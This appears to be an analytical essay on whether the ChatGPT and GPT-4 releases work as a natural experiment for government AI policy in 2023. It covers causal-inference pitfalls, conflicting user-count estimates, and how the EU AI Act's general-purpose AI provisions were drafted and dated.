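# The ChatGPT and GPT-4 releases as a natural experiment: what 2023 can and cannot show about reactions to AI breakthroughs

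## What would make the ChatGPT and GPT-4 releases a natural experiment?

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March 2023. By the end of 2023, the US president had signed an executive order on AI, 28 countries had signed a declaration on its risks, and the European Union had reached political agreement on a comprehensive AI law. People who work on AI policy often treat 2023 as a test of political reactions to sudden improvements in AI, and they use it to predict what governments will do after the next breakthrough.

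In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control assign a treatment in a way that resembles random assignment. Here the treatment would be exposure to the two releases. Natural experiments are valuable because researchers can't run a real experiment on governments. At first sight the releases look like a good candidate because they came suddenly, no government ordered them, and a great deal happened afterwards.

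### November 2022 to December 2023

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) described it as a version, adapted for dialogue, of a model that had finished training early that year. Staff expected little. In an account that Willison (2023) reposted, the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week; a million came in five days.
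- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4. Willison (2023) copied out the announcement the same day. In it OpenAI reported "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" and six months of work, before launch, on making the model more accurate and easier to control.
- 29 March: An open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asks all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter bears the date 22 March, but it came out a week later, according to DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023).
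- 30 March: Italy's data protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected to missing privacy notices, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, inaccurate output and the absence of any age check, as Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, set out. Under the terms in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, the regulator's notice of 12 April, OpenAI had until 30 April to comply. Access returned in late April.
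- 16 May: A US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rules for AI. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists three witnesses: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University.
- 30 May: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many scientists sign a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made it public.
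- 21 July: Seven companies, OpenAI among them, agree to voluntary safety commitments that the White House had brokered, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* also announced that an executive order was on the way.
- 30 October: President Biden signs the order. Many of its provisions, the magazine TIME noted, told government agencies to write guidance or reports.
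- 1 November: Officials from 28 countries meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and sign a declaration on the risks of powerful AI.
- 8 December: EU negotiators announce political agreement on the AI Act, a law the EU had first announced in April 2021.

These events differed greatly in force. The Italian order switched a service off within days, the July commitments were promises, and the AI Act was a statute that would not apply for years. Governments also did not move in one direction all year. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the British government, in its 2023 white paper on AI, held that it "would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the class of broadly capable models behind ChatGPT. The same government hosted the Bletchley summit that autumn.

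### The claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the claim is that a capability shock, meaning a sudden, visible rise in what AI systems can do, caused the governance response of 2023, and that the next shock will therefore cause another. This combines a causal claim about the past with a forecast, and the forecast could be wrong even if the causal claim is true.

A weaker claim is that the releases changed a response that would have happened anyway. They may have sped it up, so that rules already being drafted arrived sooner. They may have enlarged it, so that legislatures passed more than they otherwise would have. Or they may have redirected it, and without them Europe would still have had its AI Act, but with less in it about models like GPT-4. Each of these could be true for different governments. The distinction matters for planning. If the releases mainly accelerated existing drafts,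 then a breakthrough that comes when no drafts exist may produce very little, and the useful work is to write drafts in advance.

Even careful writers move between these forms. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, and found that support for regulating AI had risen from 56% to 74%. They say that they "cannot rule out other simultaneous influences". Soon after, they reason that, since AI tends to advance suddenly, one can expect "substantial jumps in support for AI regulation as AI advances". They base this forecast mostly on the view of many analysts, who credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation. The survey itself cannot show that ChatGPT caused the rise in support, because it has no group of officials whom ChatGPT did not reach. It also measures support for regulation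 rather than regulation itself.

An essay in the newsletter The Option Space calls ChatGPT a "type of early warning shot", meaning an event that makes extreme future risks salient to policymakers and the public. It explains the effect using the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when three streams meet: a problem that has become undeniable, a workable proposal that experts have already prepared, and favourable politics. Together they open a policy window, usually a short one, and someone has to be ready to push a proposal through it. The essay attributes open letters, amendments to the EU AI Act and new AI safety institutes to the 2023 window, but adds that it produced no binding international agreement.

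Kingdon's scheme fits poorly with the strong claim, though people often cite the two together. In his account, a shock supplies the problem and perhaps some of the politics, but the proposals come from elsewhere, usually earlier. The EU had its draft, and EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) points out that the US standards agency NIST had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk six months before the White House commitments. Someone who believes in policy windows should therefore expect the same shock to have a large effect in a year when proposals already exist and little effect in a year when they don't.

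### A storm and two towns

The argument's terms are easier to see in an example without politics. Suppose a storm knocks out the street lights in one of two neighbouring towns for months. Burglaries in that town rise from 20 a month to 30, while in the other town they rise from 20 to 24.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the supposed cause. Here, it is the number of burglaries the dark town would have had if its lights had stayed on. No police record contains that number, but researchers can guess it from what happened in the neighbouring town. If the dark town would have followed the same course as the lit one, it would have had 24 burglaries, so the darkness accounts for 6 of the 10 extra burglaries. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences because it subtracts one town's change from the other's.

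A confounder is something that affects the outcome and is also associated with the supposed cause. If the storm also flooded the dark town's police station, burglaries may have risen because the police were missing, and an analyst could wrongly attribute that rise to the darkness. A mediator is a step through which the cause produces its effect. For example, darkness keeps people indoors, so the streets are empty and burglars are less likely to be seen. An analyst should adjust for a confounder but not for a mediator, since removing the effect of the empty streets would remove part of the effect of the darkness. The pre-trend is the direction in which burglaries were already moving before the storm. If they had been rising since the summer in the dark town but not next door, the figure of 6 is too high.

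Many events of 2023 were mediators. An Associated Press report in PBS's *Watch live* described the pause letter as a response to the release of GPT-4, which makes the letter a step between the release and the response in Congress. Liguori and Foco name two triggers for the Italian order, months of heavy media coverage and a data breach that had exposed users' chats. The coverage is plausibly a mediator. The breach could not have happened without the release of ChatGPT, but it was unrelated to the system's capability, so it is part of the effect of the release but not of the effect of a capability shock.

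Scholars disagree about what counts as a natural experiment. In *Natural Experiments*, Titiunik (2020) finds that some researchers reserve the term for cases where someone else assigned people at random, as in the Vietnam draft lottery. Most use it more loosely, for outside events that sorted people "as if" at random. *Conceptualising Natural and Quasi Experiments in Public Health* (2020) mentions a further distinction that reserves "natural" for unplanned events, which would exclude a product launch because it is planned.

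Titiunik objects mainly to the looser usage, because an event can come from outside without making the groups it creates comparable. She gives the example of selecting applications by pointing a fan at the pile and taking whichever fall to the floor. Nobody controls the result, but if the pile is in alphabetical order and the top sheets fly first, the selection favours applicants with surnames early in the alphabet and any traits that correlate with those surnames. Similarly, even if an analyst shows that no government chose the date of ChatGPT's launch, the launch might still have coincided with other things that influence governments.

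### The number nobody has

Let Y be some measure of the governance response in 2023, for instance the number of binding AI rules that governments agreed by December. Write Y(1) for its value with the releases and Y(0) for its value without them. The effect of the releases is then

$$\text{effect} = Y(1) - Y(0).$$

In the standard notation that Titiunik uses, the outcome anyone can observe is

$$Y = Z \cdot Y(1) + (1 - Z) \cdot Y(0),$$

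where Z is 1 if the treatment happened and 0 if it did not. OpenAI released both systems, so Z is 1, the second term drops out, and the historical record contains Y(1) only. More archives or better surveys would measure Y(1) more exactly and leave Y(0) as blank as before. Every statement about what the releases caused therefore contains an estimate of Y(0), whether or not its author has noticed.

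The usual hidden estimate is the year before. Somebody compares 2023 with 2022, sees a large difference and credits ChatGPT with all of it. But that difference has two parts:

$$Y_{2023} - Y_{2022} = \big[Y_{2023}(1) - Y_{2023}(0)\big] + \big[Y_{2023}(0) - Y_{2022}\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect. The second is the change that would have come anyway, which in the dark town was 4 burglaries out of 10. A simple before-and-after comparison assumes the second bracket is zero, and so does the strong claim that the releases caused the whole response. The weaker claims differ from the strong claim on the size of the second bracket, which they allow to be large.

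### Two cleaner cases

Italy's loss of access to ChatGPT came close to a natural experiment, though on programmers and not on governments. France, Austria and Spain kept access, and the Italian regulator acted on privacy grounds unrelated to how much code Italians were writing. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub with users in Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program fell by about half in the first two business days, but total activity showed no clear change.

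A year later the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used different measures of output. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, while less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two business days without ChatGPT. The main finding had reversed, although the ban and the basic design were the same. *Beyond Code* (2025), which studies the same ban with France or Portugal as the control, warns that the mix of users may differ between countries even where overall activity looks alike. These studies had a known start date and thousands of people on each side of a border, whereas a study of governments would have a few dozen units at most, hardly any of them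 untreated.

The other case is closer in form. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, treats ChatGPT as a "plausibly exogenous shock" because events at OpenAI were external to banking. That is reasonable for the release itself, but the study counts a bank as treated if it mentioned generative AI in its regulatory filings after early 2023. Banks decide what to mention, so Titiunik's point about the fan applies. It is even harder to treat the release as exogenous for governments, because OpenAI was less removed from AI policy than from banking.

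### What the design needs

- An outside cause. The treatment should come from beyond the process under study. No legislature picked OpenAI's launch dates, but the company helped to shape the response: Altman met members of Congress at private dinners as well as testifying, according to MIT Technology Review's *Four lessons from 2023 that tell us where AI regulation is going*. OpenAI also thought about reactions before it launched. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) it describes hiring forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the release would affect racing between developers.
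- A well-defined treatment. Analysts should be able to say what changed. In November 2022 it was largely access, since the underlying model had existed for months; in March 2023 it was a new model, arriving in the middle of a debate that had already begun.
- No anticipation. If governments act before the event because they see it coming, the "before" period is no longer a fair baseline. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, "perhaps anticipating the release of ChatGPT", as *From Turing to Tomorrow* puts it. That is a guess, and a doubtful one, but the case is in trouble either way: if officials did not foresee ChatGPT, then AI policy was already on the move without it.
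- No interference. One unit's treatment should not change another unit's outcome. In 2023 governments watched each other closely, and MIT Technology Review describes the American executive order as strategically timed to land just before the Bletchley summit and the last EU negotiations. Some of what looks like many governments reacting to ChatGPT was governments reacting to one another.
- A comparison. Some units must go untreated, and for reasons unrelated to how they would have behaved. Titiunik writes the minimum condition as 0 < p < 1, where p is a unit's chance of getting the treatment: every unit could have gone either way. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world on the same day, which puts p at or near 1 for most governments. The exceptions that Kreitmeir and Raschky list include China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which differ from the United States or the EU in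 nearly everything that bears on how a country regulates technology. Missing access did not keep the news out either. China, where ChatGPT was unavailable, put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023.

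## What exactly was the shock?

ChatGPT's launch changed four things within a few weeks. The public got a more capable model than any it had used before, and got it in a chat window, whereas earlier models had mostly reached programmers. The service was free, and tens of millions of people tried it within two months. These changes form a bundled treatment, meaning that they arrived together and nobody can tell their separate effects apart. It is therefore unclear how much governments were reacting to what the new models could do, although people who forecast politics from 2023 usually assume that this was the cause. GPT-4 followed fifteen weeks later with a different mixture of changes.

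### The model changed least

OpenAI built ChatGPT by fine-tuning, or training further, a GPT-3.5 model that was already most of a year old. OpenAI says on its launch page that it used the same method as for InstructGPT, an earlier model for following written instructions, with "slight differences in the data collection setup". Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjusted the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scored highly. It repeated this process several times. OpenAI had already applied this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to an earlier language model, GPT-2, in 2019,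 and it added the conversations for ChatGPT.

Developers could already use models closely related to ChatGPT. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces the GPT-3.5 series to code-davinci-002, a model for writing computer code that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI fine-tuned it on examples to make text-davinci-002, used RLHF to produce text-davinci-003, and then tuned a further version, gpt-3.5-turbo, for chat. OpenAI's index of models, as copied in an answer on Microsoft Learn, listed only the first three as the GPT-3.5 series.

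OpenAI released text-davinci-003 to developers on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, as saying that it "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than the model it was built on. Leike was describing text-davinci-003, but OpenAI made ChatGPT in the same way from the same series. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT breaks user records*, published that December, reports that Altman also said the basic model behind ChatGPT had been available for months.

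The tuning still made a difference that newcomers would notice. OpenAI's launch page compares the two models' responses to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's response described a happy visit as if it had happened, while ChatGPT's said that Columbus died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit. Outsiders also had some reason to think ChatGPT was a new generation of model, because OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5 (AIwire, 2022).

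This complicates the idea of a capability shock. The progress became visible suddenly, but it had taken more than two years, counting from GPT-3 in 2020. The size of the shock therefore depended on what each person had already seen. A legislator who had never tried GPT-3 saw all of that progress in one afternoon, while someone who had used text-davinci-002 all summer saw rather little that was new. In November 2022, most politicians had not seen any of the earlier models.

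### The chat window and the price

KubeDojo's *The Product Shock*, an online history of the launch, argues that what changed on 30 November was packaging. Earlier language models completed a piece of text and stopped. ChatGPT let users reply that an answer was too long or missed the point, so they could improve on a mediocre first answer. They also didn't need a programming account or a manual to use it.

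Around the end of January 2023, US Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written in full from a two-sentence prompt, according to LexisNexis. The older text-davinci-003 could probably have written it too. Lieu has a computer science degree and might have managed to use that model through the developer tools, but few other members of Congress would have.

OpenAI made ChatGPT free during the preview because it wanted feedback, and it ran a contest offering up to $500 in credits for reports of bad output. It kept the free version when it added a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. Developers didn't get access to the chat model until March, according to Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, and then paid a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003. OpenAI had released GPT-3 to developers first.

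OpenAI introduced free access and the chat window on the same web page on the same day. It never offered the public a free text-completion box or a subscriber-only chatbot for long enough to compare, so any claim about whether free access or the chat window mattered more is a guess.

### How many people used it?

The claim that ChatGPT reached one million users in five days comes from OpenAI. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, tried to trace it and found only a tweet by Altman. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt it, but called it an imprecise statement from one person with a product to promote. The Decoder reported that GPT-3 took about 24 months to reach a million users, the programming assistant Copilot six months, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 two and a half months. GPT-3 is a poor comparison because OpenAI gave people access in stages.

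The figure of 100 million users in two months comes from a note of 1 February 2023 by analysts at the bank UBS, who used website traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. Reuters reported the note, and Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) carried the story, giving an estimated 100 million monthly active users in January and about 13 million visitors a day. Neowin pointed out that OpenAI had not confirmed the figure.

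Wodecki (2023), who received a copy of the UBS note, reported in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* that it gave 123 million monthly unique visitors, up 116% in a month. ITIF (2023), a policy institute, gave the UBS figure for December as 57 million users. A 116% increase on 57 million is 123 million, so the two figures evidently belong to the same series, which estimates visitors to a website. A visitor might have opened the page once without signing up, or been counted twice after using both a phone and a laptop.

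Press reports at the time also gave much lower figures. LexisNexis, citing the New York Times, put ChatGPT at more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day two months after launch. Different definitions might explain part of the gap between 30 million and 123 million, for instance if one source counted accounts and the other counted browsers. But they can't explain how 13 million daily visitors made only five million daily visits, so one of the two daily estimates for those weeks is badly wrong.

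Later retellings omitted these doubts. Fortune (2025) stated the 100 million figure as fact and called ChatGPT the fastest-growing app in the history of web applications. UBS had written only that its analysts could not recall a faster rise in a consumer internet app. Korzekwa found that the mobile game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. Downloads are easier to accumulate than active users, but the game's lead is wide. Korzekwa was more impressed that ChatGPT had grown so fast without marketing. A quick search found months of advance publicity for Pokémon GO but no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch.

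Adoption was very fast on any of these counts. But scaling the political response by the number of users can give answers that differ by a factor of four, depending on the count used. Officials may also have reacted to the reported number, whether or not it was right. KubeDojo's history claims that the 100 million figure impressed boardrooms, schools and ministries, but gives no example of a ministry acting on it.

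People also joined the discussion of ChatGPT in stages. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from 1.6 million people, posted between the launch and 1 February 2023. They used a language model to classify the tweets by attitude and to infer each person's country and occupation from their profile. About a fifth of the users joined the discussion in the first 12 days. People in jobs that need programming tended to join earlier, and each additional point on the study's programming scale was associated with a roughly 10% higher rate of joining at any given moment. People in jobs that need writing joined later and were less positive. The volume of tweets fell in mid-December and rose again in January after news of Microsoft's investment and the paid version, so part of the attention in those two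 months followed business news about a chatbot that people already knew.

Overall, 51% of the tweets were neutral and 31% positive. The conversation grew more critical over time, which Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute to sceptical newcomers rather than to early enthusiasts changing their minds. Their regression shows that people who joined later were less positive, but it uses each person's average attitude, so it can't rule out on its own that the enthusiasts also became less positive. As Rauchfleisch and colleagues stress, Twitter users are also an unusual public, with many technology workers, academics and consultants, so the shock may have looked different to legislators.

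### Comparing the releases

If some other release had changed only one of the four parts, analysts could use it to estimate that part's effect. The candidates below, from 2020 to March 2023, include Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, and the new Bing, Microsoft's search engine with an OpenAI chatbot built in.

| Release | Capability | Interface | Access | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
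| GPT-3, 2020 | Large step in generating text | Text completion | Developers, admitted in stages | About 24 months to 1 million users |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Images from a description | Prompt box on a web page | Waiting list at first | About 2.5 months to 1 million |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Images from a description | Varied with the software people ran it in | Free download | No central count, since people ran their own copies |
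| text-davinci-003, 28 November 2022 | Slight gain over models from earlier that year | Text completion | Developers, for a fee | Limited to developers and their customers |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Close to text-davinci-003 | Chat | Free in most countries | 1 million in five days; estimates of 30 to 123 million after two months |
| New Bing, 7 February 2023 | Higher, with an early GPT-4 | Chat inside a search engine | Free preview with a waiting list | Hard to separate from ordinary Bing use |
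| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Higher | The existing ChatGPT window | $20 a month | Hard to separate from ChatGPT's |

The two models released in late November 2022 offer the best comparison. They were nearly equal in capability, yet one interested developers and the other became world news. This is good evidence that capability alone did not produce the shock. It doesn't show what did, because the chat window and free access were introduced together. Capability may still have mattered, since a free chatbot running on a much weaker model might have quickly lost people's interest.

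DALL-E 2 also had a simple web page and could astonish people, but the public discussed it far less. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest three reasons: far more jobs involve writing than making pictures, readers find machine-written text harder to recognise than machine-made images, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI made people take ChatGPT more seriously. The third reason can't account for ChatGPT's first million users, who came weeks before Microsoft announced its new investment in January. The first two concern the kind of capability. DALL-E 2 also began with a waiting list, which ChatGPT did not have, so the two releases differ in both medium and access.

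Comparing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2 doesn't isolate the effect of access. Both made images and only Stable Diffusion was free for anybody to copy, but they came from different companies, and Stable Diffusion arrived four months later, when DALL-E 2 had already made people curious. Stable Diffusion also helped to cause the release of ChatGPT, so researchers can't treat the two releases as separate trials. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody at the company had been very taken with the chatbot. According to the Forbes account, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI shelved it in autumn 2022 in favour of more specialised tools. It reversed course in November, when those had failed to catch on internally and tools like Stable Diffusion were taking off.

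The GPT-4 release put a stronger model behind a chat window that people already knew, but it also narrowed access, which makes the effect of capability hard to isolate. Users reached the new model through the paid ChatGPT Plus, as Business Today (2023) reported. Some had already used it without knowing, because the new Bing had been running an early version for five weeks, as Microsoft confirmed on the day GPT-4 launched. A larger problem is that by March 2023 journalists, teachers and legislators had spent three months with ChatGPT and were waiting for its successor. When doctors give the same patients two drugs in turn, they leave a gap so that the first can wear off, but the effects of ChatGPT had not worn off when GPT-4 arrived. The alarm that followed may have been a response to GPT-4, a delayed response to ChatGPT that GPT-4 triggered, or something that only the sequence could have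 produced.

### Why the bundle has no single effect

Let c stand for the stronger model, i for the chat interface and a for free access, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. Write Y(c, i, a) for the governance response. Adoption has no letter of its own because OpenAI could not release it. The public adopted ChatGPT because of the other three, which makes adoption a mediator. The effect of capability is then

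$$Y(1, i, a) - Y(0, i, a).$$

This expression has four values, one for each combination of i and a, and they can differ. In an invented example, a stronger model alone leads to 1 parliamentary hearing, a free chat window with a weak model also leads to 1, the two together lead to 10, and neither leads to none. The stronger model therefore adds 1 hearing without the free chat window and 9 with it. Both numbers correctly measure the effect of capability, but an average of them would describe neither situation.

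In this example, the whole package causes 10 hearings, but that number predicts the response only to another package of the same kind. The next capability jump could take several other forms. If a laboratory trains a much stronger model and keeps it for its own researchers, c changes but the public has nothing to try. If it sells the model only to selected companies, the public again sees little. If it puts the model into a chatbot that people use every day, they may notice better answers, but the chat window can't surprise them again because they have known it for years.

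Hatz and colleagues attribute the whole change between the two waves of their survey of local US officials to AI capability when they forecast further jumps "as AI advances". But the releases they list from around that time came from several companies and included free and paid products for both text and images: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Bing's chatbot and Google's Bard. Their data would fit equally well with the view that officials responded to having a chatbot on their own phones for the first time.

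### A staged event or a quiet preview?

Accounts differ on how far OpenAI planned the attention the launch received. Rauchfleisch and colleagues call the launch a "carefully staged, high-visibility occasion", with coordinated announcements across blogs, news media and social platforms. They borrow the idea of a media event from communication research and compare such launches with Apple's keynotes.

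People at OpenAI describe a much smaller event. On launch day, Altman posted a thread calling ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release". According to the account that Willison reposted, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Staff later put the phrase "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers. John Schulman, who helped build the system, expected it to gain a following, but nothing like its mainstream popularity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* states that the release "mostly targeted a small group of AI researchers and enthusiasts".

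Most of this testimony comes from insiders speaking after a triumph, when surprise makes a good story. Better evidence comes from Altman's thread, which he wrote before anyone knew the outcome, and from Korzekwa, an outsider who looked for advance coverage and found none. The claim that the launch was staged rests mainly on its form, a free public website with an invitation to try it. The tweets that Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed show how people reacted, but are little evidence of what OpenAI intended. OpenAI did choose the form of the launch, but it seems not to have foreseen the scale of the response.

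If OpenAI deliberately made the launch a major event, the shock was partly a product of the process researchers want to study. A company that can attract attention at will can also time a release with legislators in mind, and could make the next one quieter. If the launch was instead a modest preview that drew far more attention than OpenAI expected, its date was unrelated to any government's calendar, as a natural experiment requires. But then the size of the shock was largely an accident, and a forecaster has little reason to expect another of the same size.

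The modest reading does not make the timing random either. According to Forbes, OpenAI revived the chatbot partly because public interest in generative AI was already climbing. That interest could also have reached legislators by other routes, which would make it a confounder. The claim of an outside shock is even weaker for GPT-4, because OpenAI had consulted forecasters about the release's timing and publicity and could hardly have been surprised by the attention.

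## Which rules of 2023 were already being written?

Governments usually take years to write a law, and officials had already drafted many of the measures that people now credit to ChatGPT. An analyst can identify these with a dating test, which needs three facts about each measure: when a government first proposed it, when its text settled, and what the drafters changed after 30 November 2022. The answers put the measure into one of four groups:

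- Unaffected: the text settled before ChatGPT appeared, or it came out later but followed the earlier drafts.
- Sped up: the government finished sooner than it had planned before the launch.
- Altered in content: a proposal already existed, and drafters then added or rewrote parts of it.
- New: nobody in government had proposed it before the launch.

A text settled on 18 November 2022 can't be a response to a product released on 30 November, so the test can rule out ChatGPT as a cause. But it can't show that the releases caused a provision that first appeared in 2023, because officials may have been about to write it anyway. Showing that a measure sped up is harder still, because it requires a timetable from before the launch, and governments often miss their timetables for ordinary reasons.

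Dating the parts of a large law separately also helps. The EU AI Act has more than a hundred articles, and some of its ideas are over two years older than others.

### The EU AI Act before ChatGPT

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission proposes a text. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament each adopt a position on it. The three then negotiate a final version in meetings called trilogues. The Council presidency, which drafts the Council's compromises, passes to a different member state every six months. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic held the presidency in turn from July 2021 to December 2022.

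The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, attached duties to uses of AI rather than to the technology. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, explains that a system for screening job applicants would face strict obligations, while a spam filter would not. The scheme did not deal well with a model that could do both jobs and many others. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, and recalls that the institute and other groups pointed out this gap in a public consultation in August 2021.

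Slovenia's presidency was the first to write general-purpose AI into the Council's text, and it did so to exempt most of it from the law. Slovenia presented its draft on 30 November 2021, exactly a year before ChatGPT's release, according to a French presidency note of May 2022 (Council of the EU, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil*, 2022). Under the draft's Article 52a, putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring that system under the Act. Responsibility would fall on whoever gave the system a purpose that the Act covered. If a small firm had built a recruitment tool on a large American model, the obligations would have fallen on the firm and not on the model's developer. An explanatory paragraph, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), listed question answering, translation and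 video generation as examples of what such systems do. Uuk describes the Slovenian text as an early hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, which is a generous reading because the text proposed an exemption.

France reversed the rule in its draft of 13 May 2022, which replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. If a general-purpose system "may be used" for a high-risk purpose, or as a component of a high-risk system, its developer would have to meet many of the requirements for high-risk AI. These covered risk management, training data, technical documentation, instructions for users, and accuracy and security. The developer would assess its own compliance, keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years, and give companies that built on its system the information they needed to comply themselves.

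The French draft also made two large exceptions to these requirements. It exempted small and medium-sized companies, and any developer that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as the developer did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Even so, the software trade association BSA objected in September 2022, in *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, that the proposal would burden open-source developers whether or not they put anything on the market. The dispute over whether developers should answer for what others do with their models was well under way before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

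The Czech presidency then softened the French text. Under its draft of 23 September 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the requirements would no longer apply directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first have to carry out an impact assessment and then set out how each requirement should apply in an implementing act, a detailed measure that member states help to control. The draft also mentioned "generative AI systems" and listed text, video and images as their output.

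The Council's working party discussed a further version on 25 October and 8 November. On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the final text to ministers "without any changes", according to a Council of the EU note of 25 November. The minutes of the meeting, the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022), confirm the date. Germany said in an attached statement that it supported the text but wanted improvements on some points. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days after the ambassadors met, and the ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December.

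EU ambassadors had approved the Council's rules on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November, and the rules dated back to the French draft of May. The Council formally adopted them on 6 December, so the adoption date alone could give the false impression that Europe's governments responded to ChatGPT within a week. Ministers could in principle have rewritten the rules in the six days after the launch, but the press release on the adoption, the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), describes them in nearly the same words as the note of 25 November. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, also reported in *Artificial intelligence EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* that the provision on implementing acts came from earlier Czech drafts.

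*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) makes a milder version of the same mistake. It says ChatGPT caught European policymakers "off-guard" and presents the concept of general-purpose AI as the most important addition from the December 2023 negotiations. The Council had already been using that concept for two years. The negotiators instead added a separate set of duties for the models themselves.

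The dates rule out ChatGPT as a cause, but not AI progress in general. By September 2022 the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were already out, and GPT-3 was two years old. Officials who wrote "generative AI systems" into a draft that month may well have had such products in mind. If so, Europe was already adjusting its law to what AI could do, a few paragraphs at a time and without a public shock. This would support the view that capabilities drive regulation, but count against the view that regulation comes only after a sudden and visible jump.

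### What changed in 2023

Parliament's voting dates give no sign that ChatGPT sped up the EU's AI Act. The Council's note of 25 November 2022, written before the launch, says that Parliament's two lead committees planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023. They voted on 11 May, about six weeks late, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The full Parliament voted on 14 June, and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the result as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. EU legislation often slips, so ChatGPT need not have caused the delay.

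Lawmakers also hoped to finish the Act by the end of 2023, ahead of the European elections of 2024, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy explained in *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. Those elections were due in 2024 regardless of what OpenAI released.

The content of the AI Act changed much more than the pace of the legislation. Parliament's text of June 2023 added Article 28b on foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The committees' press release used the phrase "foundation models like GPT", about the most direct trace of OpenAI's products in the official documents. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls Parliament's text the first draft to take full account of developments in general-purpose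 AI.

Under the Council's text, a developer had duties only if its system might serve a high-risk use, and only after the Commission had adapted the requirements. The Commission had up to 18 months from the Act's entry into force to do so. Parliament's text wrote duties for developers of foundation models directly into the law, and these applied before anybody built a product on the model. Developers of generative models had extra duties. Parliament did not treat foundation models as high-risk by default, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) stresses, so they escaped the Act's heaviest obligations. But a developer could no longer avoid the rules by telling customers not to use its model for hiring or credit decisions.

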